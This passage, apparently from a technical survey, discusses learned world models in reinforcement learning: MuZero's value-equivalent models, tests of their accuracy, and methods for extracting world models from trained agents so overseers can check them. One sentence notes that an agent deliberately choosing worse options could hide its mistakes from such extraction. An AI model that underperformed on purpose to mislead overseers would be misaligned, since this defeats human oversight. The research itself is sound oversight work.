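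Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies. Their version of MuZero stores earlier policies with their approximate value functions, and adds a loss that penalizes the model for getting those values wrong. After 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, it had a somewhat higher median score than their unmodified version. The stored policies are still a narrow set, because they all come from one agent learning to pursue the same reward.

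### Random models and the variance term

MuZero's original model is deterministic, so it predicts a single next latent state for each action. If a model instead draws the next state at random from a predicted distribution, value-based training can favour false certainty, as the example of a next state worth 0 or 1 showed. Voelcker and colleagues trace this to an extra variance term in the loss. If $x$ is the real next state, $\hat x$ is an independent sample from the model and $V$ is the value function, the expected loss is

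$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat x) - V(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)] - \mathbb{E}[V(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat x)] + \mathrm{Var}[V(x)]$$

The first term on the right is the error that training should reduce. The middle term penalises the model for predicting varied outcomes, even when the real outcomes vary just as much. The last term depends only on the environment.

Training can also favour a model that gets the average value wrong, unlike the falsely certain model in the earlier example. Suppose an action leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability 0.6 and to a bad state, worth 0, with probability 0.4. No other next state is possible. The correct model has a loss of 0 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, while a model that always predicts the good state has a loss of 0.16 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.40. Training therefore favours the second model, which values the action at 1 instead of 0.6 and never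 shows the bad outcome.

Averaging the values of several samples before comparing them with the real one reduces the problem, because it divides the variance term by the number of samples. In this example, the loss is lowest when the model gives the good state a probability of 0.70 with two samples and about 0.63 with four. The correction by Voelcker and colleagues subtracts the remaining variance, which they can estimate from the same $n$ samples:

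$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(\hat x_i) - V(x)\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}[V(\hat x)]$$

With this loss, the best model in the example gives the good state its true probability of 0.6. The correction needs at least two samples from the model but no extra data from the environment.

MuZero's loss has a second problem with random models, because it trains the value function on predicted states. Even a perfect model will sometimes sample the good state when the record contains the bad one. Whichever state the model samples, the real state is worth 0.6 on average, so a value function trained only on such pairs would assign both states the same value, 0.6. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, since it only ensures the average value is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and a standard value-learning method for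 the value function.

Deterministic models avoid both problems. If states and values vary continuously, some latent state has the same value as the average over the real outcomes, so a deterministic model can be value equivalent for one step even in a random environment. But that latent state may not correspond to anything that could really happen. Self-prediction can also pull the model away from that state, towards the average of the possible next latent states. The value of this average state generally differs from the average value unless the value function is affine in the latent state.

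Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and ten possible successors per state, using models too small to represent all the transitions. The correction made no difference in nearly deterministic problems. In more random ones, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted values, beating even maximum likelihood. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models started training with very random predictions. With the correction, training still tended to get stuck when the environment had little randomness.

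They then tested seven control tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss, which trained both the model and the value function. It helped less when the value loss trained only the model, and made little difference on the dog tasks. Random models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks even though the simulator is deterministic, perhaps because a random model's errors are harder for a policy to exploit. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best overall.

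### How much separation remains

An engineer can copy the weights of MuZero's network $g$, but they are of little use alone. The network accepts only latent states from MuZero's encoder, and only MuZero's value and policy network can use its output. All three networks also learn together from one loss, so their training objectives are not separate.

Whether another policy could use a model depends on what the model's training keeps fixed. The table compares value-equivalent models with the one-step model and the successor measure, which predicts the states one policy will reach.

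| Model | Can a new policy use it? | Can it serve a new reward? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Yes, where the model is accurate | Yes, if the state records what the reward depends on |
| Successor measure | No | Yes, if the reward depends on single states |
| Proper value equivalence for all policies | Yes | No |
| MuZero | No guarantee beyond its current policy | No |

A model that is proper value equivalent for all policies is enough to compare any two of them, but only on the original reward. If the vase's owner added a penalty for breakage, the hall model, in which the vase never breaks, would still give both routes the same value. Retraining the value function inside that model would not help, because the model has no information about the vase breaking.

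MuZero's model also depends on the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training on values alone does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy changes, so an overseer's copy can go out of date, just as a jumpy world model can.

Adding an overseer's functions to the training would make the model more widely useful, but it would also leave the model less freedom to omit details, which is what made it easy to learn. In the world with ten states and four actions, a model already needs the complete transition function to answer ten independent questions about the effects of every action.

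## What tests of MuZero's learned model found

Theory guarantees little about MuZero's model for policies other than the agent's current one, so He, Moerland and colleagues tested the model on other policies in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, the setting that suits MuZero best.

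### Accuracy for the agent's own policy and for others

To measure *value error*, He and colleagues gave the model a real starting state and a list of $h$ actions. They added up the rewards it predicted and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the real environment:

$$\text{value error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\Big|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $u$ the predicted one. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. If a list of eight actions topples the pole after five steps, but the model predicts a reward of 1 for all eight, the error is 3 before discounting. For a whole policy, the measure averages these differences over the action lists the policy would produce before taking the absolute value. Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel, which makes the test fairly lenient.

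Even for the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero only at short horizons. It grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was trained on rollouts of these lengths, so unfamiliar horizons cannot explain the growth. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

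The next experiment covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, 256 in all, and every sequence of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

No sensible policy would choose many of these lists, so He and colleagues also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. At a horizon of 50 steps, errors were much larger and the effect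 was stronger. This limits planning, because a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

### Search without the policy's guidance

MuZero's policy network normally guides the search. It gives each action a probability, called the *policy prior*, and at each simulated state $z$ the search tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

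$Q$ is the search's current estimate of the action's value, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly. Among untried actions, one with a prior of 0.9 gets nine times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.1.

He et al. replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, which favours no action, and called the result "free search". They also removed the value network from the search and estimated values from random rollouts inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true environment in place of the model.

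| Environment | Learned model, free search | Learned model, MuZero's own prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the true model | Better than the policy network alone, but gained far less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone, but gained far less than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

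The policy prior seems to steer the search towards actions for which the learned model is more accurate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that simulated paths had smaller value errors under MuZero's prior than under a uniform one. Extra simulations quickly made up for the missing prior when the search used the true model, but not when it used the learned one. The evidence from Breakout is weaker, because the gap between search with and without the prior was no larger with the learned model than with the true one. The search method may partly explain this.

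MuZero's policy network keeps the search away from the model's errors, so an engineer who copies the model without it loses that protection. An overseer has a similar problem, because the actions most worth checking are often unusual, and the model predicts those least accurately.

If the model is this limited, something else must explain MuZero's success, and He and colleagues suggest that the model mainly helps the agent represent values and policies better. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had already found that planning helps most during training. Across eight tasks, a version of MuZero that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7% of the full agent's performance. This rose to 68.5% when deeper search was added only to compute training targets, and to 66.7% when it was added only to choose actions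 during training. Looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

Jinke He and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to other agents with world models, especially those trained with additional losses. They expect models trained with richer losses to generalise better when data is scarce.

### What the latent states encode

According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the model MuZero learned for Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The real state is the car's position and speed. MuZero's latent state had four numbers, which the paper projected into three dimensions to plot.

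The plots largely recovered the real state space, but warped. States lay close together if the car could move quickly between them, and states with similar values formed groups. Two states with nearly the same position and speed could lie far apart if the car needed a long detour to get between them.

MuZero can reach a latent state either by encoding a real observation or by simulating actions from an earlier latent state. When de Vries and colleagues plotted the same successful drive both ways, the two paths ran through completely different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss does nothing to prevent this. A person who learned to read the encoded states could therefore misread the simulated ones, which contain the forecast.

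In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few simulated moves but became blurry by about 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the paddle, the ball and the ghosts blurred or vanished. In Breakout, the decoder could miss the ball even without any simulation.

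Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between the board games and the Atari games mainly to visual complexity. The Go and Gomoku networks receive grids of zeros and ones that mark the stones, while the Atari networks receive 96×96-pixel colour images. Size may also matter, since decoding was less accurate on the 15×15 Gomoku board than on the smaller Go board. In every game, the model was trained to simulate only five steps ahead. The board-game models still followed the real game well beyond that, but the Atari models drifted from it.

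Legibility also depended on the policy, and the model was easiest to read in situations the agent often encountered. The decoder did worse on states from the start of training, which the finished agent rarely visits. In Go and Gomoku it showed blurry stones that were not on the board, and in the Atari games it left out common objects.

These results come from models that were trained to support a decoder. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained a decoder on ordinary MuZero's latent states without letting that training change them. In Chaser, a maze game, the latent state held the character's precise position for the current frame but lost it within five simulated steps. A version trained with reconstruction kept track of the character.

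### How planning absorbs errors

MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model partly because its search averages many predictions. Suppose an action is really worth 0.6 and three simulated states after it give estimates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The errors of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 cancel, so the average is right. Averaging would not help if all three estimates were 0.8.

Guei and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's predicted values fluctuated above and below the right level, so averages over 15 or 30 simulated steps were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no real difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. They argue that tree search still settles on the best action if the average error for each action shrinks to zero as the search continues. That condition fails if the model consistently overestimates the value of one action.

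MuZero played better when its model was better. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had a near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search used thousands of simulations, possibly because it relied more on predictions far from the real state.

MuZero's value predictions can stay accurate even when the predicted position makes no sense. Its search isn't given the rules, so in Gomoku it sometimes placed stones on occupied points or kept playing after one side had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted winner remained accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game. This is good enough for choosing a move, but a person could not use those boards to check why the model predicted a win.

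### What repairs cost

Engineers have tried to make MuZero's model more faithful by adding reconstruction or self-prediction to its training. Self-prediction is added as a *consistency loss*, which pulls simulated latent states towards encoded ones. Guei and colleagues measured how the decoder used for reconstruction affected playing strength. The board-game figures are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder set at 1,000.

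| Game | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,000 | 1,089 |
| Gomoku | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| Breakout | 383 | 359 |
| Ms. Pacman | 3,733 | 4,529 |
| Pong | 20.1 | 19.7 |

These differences don't show a consistent harm or benefit. In Go, the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 across eight combinations of loss weights, with no clear trend. Hamrick and colleagues likewise found that reconstruction made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change how MuZero behaved.

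Breakout may be an exception. Its decoded screens were mostly wrong unless the reconstruction loss had a weight of at least 25, and they were much clearer when the consistency loss was also used. With the consistency loss, the agent scored 382 to 384 at the two lower reconstruction weights and 359 at the two higher ones. Making the model readable may therefore have reduced the return by about 6%, though Guei and colleagues see no clear trend in these scores either. Large weights also caused occasional spikes in the decoder's loss, which badly damaged both play and decoding until the team limited the size of each update.

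de Vries and colleagues tested both kinds of loss in smaller environments. Neither improved results in Cart Pole, which plain MuZero solved about 75% of the time. In Mountain Car, where rewards are rare, both losses sped up learning, but all versions reached the same final performance. The consistency loss also brought the encoded and simulated paths closer together.

To test the model over longer horizons, de Vries and colleagues then "blindfolded" the Mountain Car agents by showing them the real state only once every so many steps. All versions coped with gaps of ten steps, but only one, with the consistency loss and a four-number latent state, still solved the task with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run per version. They don't conflict with the large errors that He and colleagues found for other policies, because each agent here was following its own policy.

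Added losses help more when the surroundings change but the goal stays the same. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They then tested it on levels it had not seen, where the maximum score is 1.

| Loss added to MuZero | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction | 0.57 |
| Contrastive (telling the real future frame from unrelated ones) | 0.63 |
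| Self-prediction | 0.64 |

Self-prediction did better here than reconstruction, even though it produces no pictures. The fix that most helps the agent may therefore not be the one that most helps a person read the model. The added loss barely helped with only ten training levels, so the benefit also depended on varied data.

### New rewards and newer agents

In a harder test of reuse, Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, then tested it on tasks with new goals, defined by unfamiliar reward functions. MuZero's success rate was 77.2% on the training tasks and 17.7% on the new ones. When it also learned to reconstruct its observations, the rates were 74.9% and 18.5%. After further training on the new tasks, success rose to 76.7% without reconstruction and 81.7% with it, but reconstruction did not reduce the total number of failures during that training.

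Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the low success rate on new tasks. The data came from an agent pursuing the training tasks, and the loss may have favoured features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to discover what the new reward was, which would have limited its success even with a perfect model of the robot arm. The low success rate is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it might seem.

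van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test that largely removes this last problem. In their version of Mountain Car, the agent earned 4 for finishing at the top of the hill and 2 for stopping at the bottom. They then cut the reward at the top to 1 and let the agent practise only near the top, where it could observe the change. An agent that plans well with an accurate model should then head for the bottom from anywhere, without further practice.

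MuZero did not adapt immediately in a test that counts the training steps an agent needs to adapt, weighted by how often it still fails. At its best setting it scored about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for an agent without a model and an ideal score of 0. The suspected cause is that training ties MuZero's predictions to its old policy. In a simple grid world, a one-step model scored about 1,700, while models that predicted two and five steps ahead under the agent's own policy scored about 25,000 and 35,000. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), a follow-up, says the exact score depends heavily on details of the set-up and recommends reading little into it beyond whether it is zero.

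Newer agents cover many more tasks, but few studies test whether their models work for a policy with a different goal. ScaleZero, a descendant of MuZero from *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), learned 26 Atari games with a single model. It had a higher mean score than 26 specialised agents but a lower median, partly because it did badly on a few unusual games. So sharing a model across tasks can help on some and hurt on others.

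TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for simulated robots, already trains its model on self-prediction, a repair of the kind tested on MuZero. It also learns from rewards and values, and has no decoder. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extends TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks in an agent called Newt. Newt adapts quickly to unseen tasks, but it does so by training further in the real environment. Its world model also takes the task instruction as an input, so its prediction of an action's effect can change with the goal even though the physics stays the same.

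TD-MPC2's value estimates can also fail for an outside policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) controlled a simulated running dog with a stronger agent's policy and used TD-MPC2's value networks to estimate the returns. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, the networks badly underestimated the returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with the planner, which tries many random actions, partly corrected this. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) reports persistent overestimation in the same family of agents, because the planner that collects the data behaves differently from the policy whose values the agent learns. Its remedy keeps the learned policy close to the recorded data, which avoids the errors but doesn't make the value estimates more accurate away from that data.

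The best evidence for reuse comes from *PWM*, in which Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues trained a multi-task world model on recorded data and only then used it to train policies. *PWM* reports that policy training took less than ten minutes per task and gave better results than methods with access to the true dynamics. One reason is that a well-regularised model can be smoother than real physics, which makes it easier to improve a policy step by step. Such a model is useful partly because it is inaccurate, so its success doesn't show that an overseer could trust its forecasts.

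In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested TD-MPC2's forecasts more directly, using 35 models trained to swing up a pendulum. They translated the latent states into observations with a linear map and compared the predicted paths with those from a simulator. A perfect prediction scored 1, and predicting no movement scored 0. At ten steps, models with standard settings scored 0.58, while a program that looked up similar recorded states scored 0.28. The models had a statistically significant advantage in six of seven configurations at ten steps, but in none at 25.

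Francisco and colleagues then changed the latent state and checked whether the prediction changed as it would in the simulator. Predicting no change would give a relative error of 1. The average errors were 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, 1.29 to 1.61 after ten, and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. Someone using these models to predict the effect of a faster-moving pendulum would usually have done better to assume no effect. The linear map may have missed information that the model stores in a more complicated form. They also did not test a model trained with reconstruction.

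## Recovering a world model from a trained policy

MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn an explicit world model together with their policy. Many other agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn a policy, and often a value function, directly from rewards. Such an agent may still have learned how its environment works. If so, engineers might be able to extract a world model from it after training.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

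*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proved that a world model can be recovered from any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The method works out the model from the agent's policy and goals, which is the reverse of planning, where a policy is worked out from a model and a goal. It doesn't require access to the network's weights. A researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues.

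Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, which the researcher doesn't know. The robot succeeds if it presses button A and the door then opens on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or if it presses button B and the door then opens on more than $k$ of them. It can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier outcome.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings (button A) | More than $k$ openings (button B) | Better choice |
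|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The better choice switches from B to A at $k = 3$, so the probability is likely near 3/10. The researcher can stop the robot after it presses a button, because the method uses only that first action.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its *failure rate* $\delta$ is 0.1, it achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best possible probability. At $k = 2$, pressing A would give the robot only about three fifths of the best possible probability, so it still has to press B. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could press either button at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so its choices would be less informative.

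The main theorem limits the error of the estimate $\hat P$ for a transition whose true probability is $P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the maximum *depth* of the goals, where depth is the number of sub-goals a goal combines. For a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1. If $P$ is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11. If $P$ is 0.01, the error is at most √(0.0198/44.1), or about 0.02.

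If an accident happens once in 100 attempts, an error of 0.02 is twice its probability, so a recovered model could give the accident a probability of zero. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for this transition, the agent would have to handle goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. Rare events often matter most for safety, and an agent can be very capable without having learned them.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, follows a deterministic policy, and can reach any state from any other. The last assumption excludes permanent damage, so the theorem applies to the robot's hall only if someone can replace the vase after it breaks.

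Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts optimally for every goal about the next state. Its policy is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1, so no method could extract a useful estimate from it.

They tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As in the theorem, the error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the depth the agent could handle. But most transitions in this environment are impossible, so the average error could be low even if the errors on a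 few of the possible transitions were large.

### Random policies, hidden states and uneven skill

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose actions at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The guarantee is weaker because an agent can hedge between two options instead of working out which is better.

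The result also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, but only if the goals refer to true states. An agent might then achieve a goal without knowing it. For these particular goals, moving at random is the best strategy after the first action, so the agent only has to know which outcome is more likely. If the goals refer to observations, recovery can fail. In the extreme case where all states look alike, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Goals about observations are probably more realistic for a robot that sees the world through a camera.

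Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The goal "the door opens on exactly three of ten pushes" covers 120 sequences, but comparing two unbroken runs is enough. The robot in the example would bet on three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), and on one success over four failures in a row (24%). If the robot always chooses the likelier option, these two choices place the probability that a push opens the door between 0.28 and 0.32.

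A single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic, according to Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check one transition at a time and make a claim only where the agent's choices pass the check. This gives a tighter bound:

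$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The table compares the three bounds at a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 50, or 51 for Cifuentes.

| Bound | Error if $P$ = 0.5 | Error if $P$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Cifuentes, for random policies or hidden states | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Lu and colleagues, for transitions that pass the check | 0.04 | 0.01 |

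Even the tightest bound is slightly larger than a probability of 0.01.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper.

However, the check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so an overseer can use it to see which parts of the environment an agent has learned, but not to learn anything new about the environment. The agents in these experiments chose their actions by planning with an explicit model built from sampled data. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a model known to be there, but they are weaker evidence that it would work on agents trained without an explicit model.

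Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent, so the agent's choices alone would not reveal the mistake. The same problem would arise if an agent deliberately chose the worse option.

### Solving the Bellman equation for the dynamics

An agent's value estimates contain more detail than its choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use them in a method called *P-learning*. For each goal $g$, the Bellman equation links the value of an action to the states it may lead to:

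$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

Ordinary value learning uses transitions from the environment to find the action values $Q$. P-learning takes the agent's action values, policy and rewards as given and solves for the transition probabilities $P$. It starts with a guess for $P$ and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

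Many models may fit a single goal, which is the problem of value equivalence. In the earlier example, a model that always predicted state C gave the same average value as one that predicted an even chance of A or B. A second goal, for which only C has any value, rules out the first model. The action's value for this goal is 0, so C must have a probability of 0. The first goal then fixes the probabilities of A and B at 0.5 each.

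Each new goal adds an equation for the same unknown probabilities. The number of goals needed depends on how random the environment is.

| Environment with finitely many states | Number of goals that is enough |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1, for almost any reward |
| At most $N$ possible next states, already known | $N-1$ |
| At most $N$ possible next states, not known | $2N-1$ |
| No limit on randomness | As many as there are states |

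The qualifier "almost any" is needed in the deterministic case because some rewards give different states the same value. For example, if the only reward is for reaching one square of a maze, all squares at the same distance from it have the same value, and P-learning can't distinguish them. Adding small random amounts to the reward removes such ties. Using several policies or discounts with a single goal is not enough in general to determine the model. If the goals leave several models possible, the result depends on the initial guess.

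Letcher and colleagues tested this in three versions of Four Rooms. One goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly in the deterministic version, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

Another test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on only four goals, all positions for the arm's fingertip, which is far fewer than the theory requires for continuous states. Its action values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. One possible reason is that P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate to each other, which can be right even when the values themselves are inaccurate.

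The team then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal in the real environment on three new goals: a more distant fingertip position, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific rotation speed. The original agent had never received a reward that depended on speed. These results are good evidence that an extracted model can be used to train policies with other goals, at least in a small deterministic environment.

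Better agents also had more accurate models. Across Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98. Network size may explain both, so the correlation doesn't show that a better model makes the agent better.

In Mountain Car, the team extracted one model from an agent trained on position goals and another from an agent trained on speed goals. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics, so the agents' goals had little effect on the extracted model. But comparing the two models would not reveal the error they share, and comparing the members of an ensemble has the same limitation.

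P-learning works only for agents that learn action values, and it requires the reward for each goal. Letcher and colleagues have not extended it to partially observed environments or tested it in very large environments.

### Evidence inside the network

Researchers can also look for specific knowledge inside an agent. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, edited game states in Crafter and recorded how a model-free agent's value estimates changed. Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the tests, the value function rated a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe above the three states that lacked one or both. A random ranking would do so 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, was 87.7%.

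The value estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, whereas losing health through hunger or thirst brought negative rewards. Just before these deaths, the agent's value estimate was below zero 72% of the time. When the team added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

These tests show that the value function reflects certain rules, but they don't produce a model that can predict the next state.

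Other researchers use *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan, which improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

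To test whether the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues changed its activations to represent a longer route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes. Similar changes made the agent push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can plan, but the plan covers only what this agent is about to do. Like a successor measure, it can't show what would happen under another policy. The plan's range may also be limited. In a Sokoban network studied in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), plans faded after 10 to 15 squares on an enlarged board.

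### Networks that pass simple tests with incoherent models

A network can pass common tests for a world model without having a coherent one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it doesn't track the board at all.

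Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Some learned from shortest routes, with or without random variation to imitate traffic, and others from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Same continuations from same place | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
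|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variation | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when there were no detours. But even the map reconstructed from the network trained on random walks contained streets with impossible directions. These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, because the detours showed that the network trained on shortest routes could not do this. Varied training data helped, as it did with one-step models.

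*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar gap in physics. A network predicted the paths of planets accurately, but the forces it predicted after further training followed a nonsensical law.

Researchers have argued for longer about networks trained on games. Several networks were trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and probes could read the position of the pieces from them. Several groups argued that the networks used this information to choose moves, while a later analysis found the implicit model fragmented. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) examined the question in chess with 24 networks. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The networks then faced an opponent that chose legal moves to try to provoke an illegal reply.

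None of the 24 networks was fully reliable. The opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a standard network trained on 10 million random games. It succeeded in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games, but in 86% when play began with 60 random moves.

Probes could read the board, but most of the networks did not seem to use that information to choose their moves. In another test, the opponent tried to make the probe misread the board. When this led a network trained on one of the largest datasets to play an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board as the probe read it. An overseer could therefore read the board correctly and still fail to predict the move.

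### The researcher's states and the agent's own model

All these methods depend on the researcher's description of the world. Richens and colleagues phrase their goals in terms of given states, P-learning predicts given variables, and probes need labels. If the description leaves out the vase, no either-or goal can refer to it, and the extracted model will contain nothing about it, even if the agent has learned how the vase breaks.

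Another obstacle is the number of goals the agent must be competent at. According to Letcher and colleagues, the method of Richens and colleagues requires this number to be the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With five actions and a depth of 50, that is 100,000 goals for 20 states and about 98 million for 625 states.

Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows that the policy determines a model, but not that the agent uses one. Their procedure recovers an estimate of the real dynamics, which may differ from what the agent "believes". If we instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An overseer needs the real dynamics to know what an action will cause, and the agent's own model to predict what the agent will do next.

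Even the agent's own model may not determine what it does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search, and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network had looked ahead correctly in these puzzles, and it rated the position after the winning move higher 97% of the time, but its last layers shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this shift, the network chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Most of these winning moves involved a sacrifice, so someone who read only the network's look-ahead would have wrongly expected it to attack rather than play a quiet move.

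## World models that people can read

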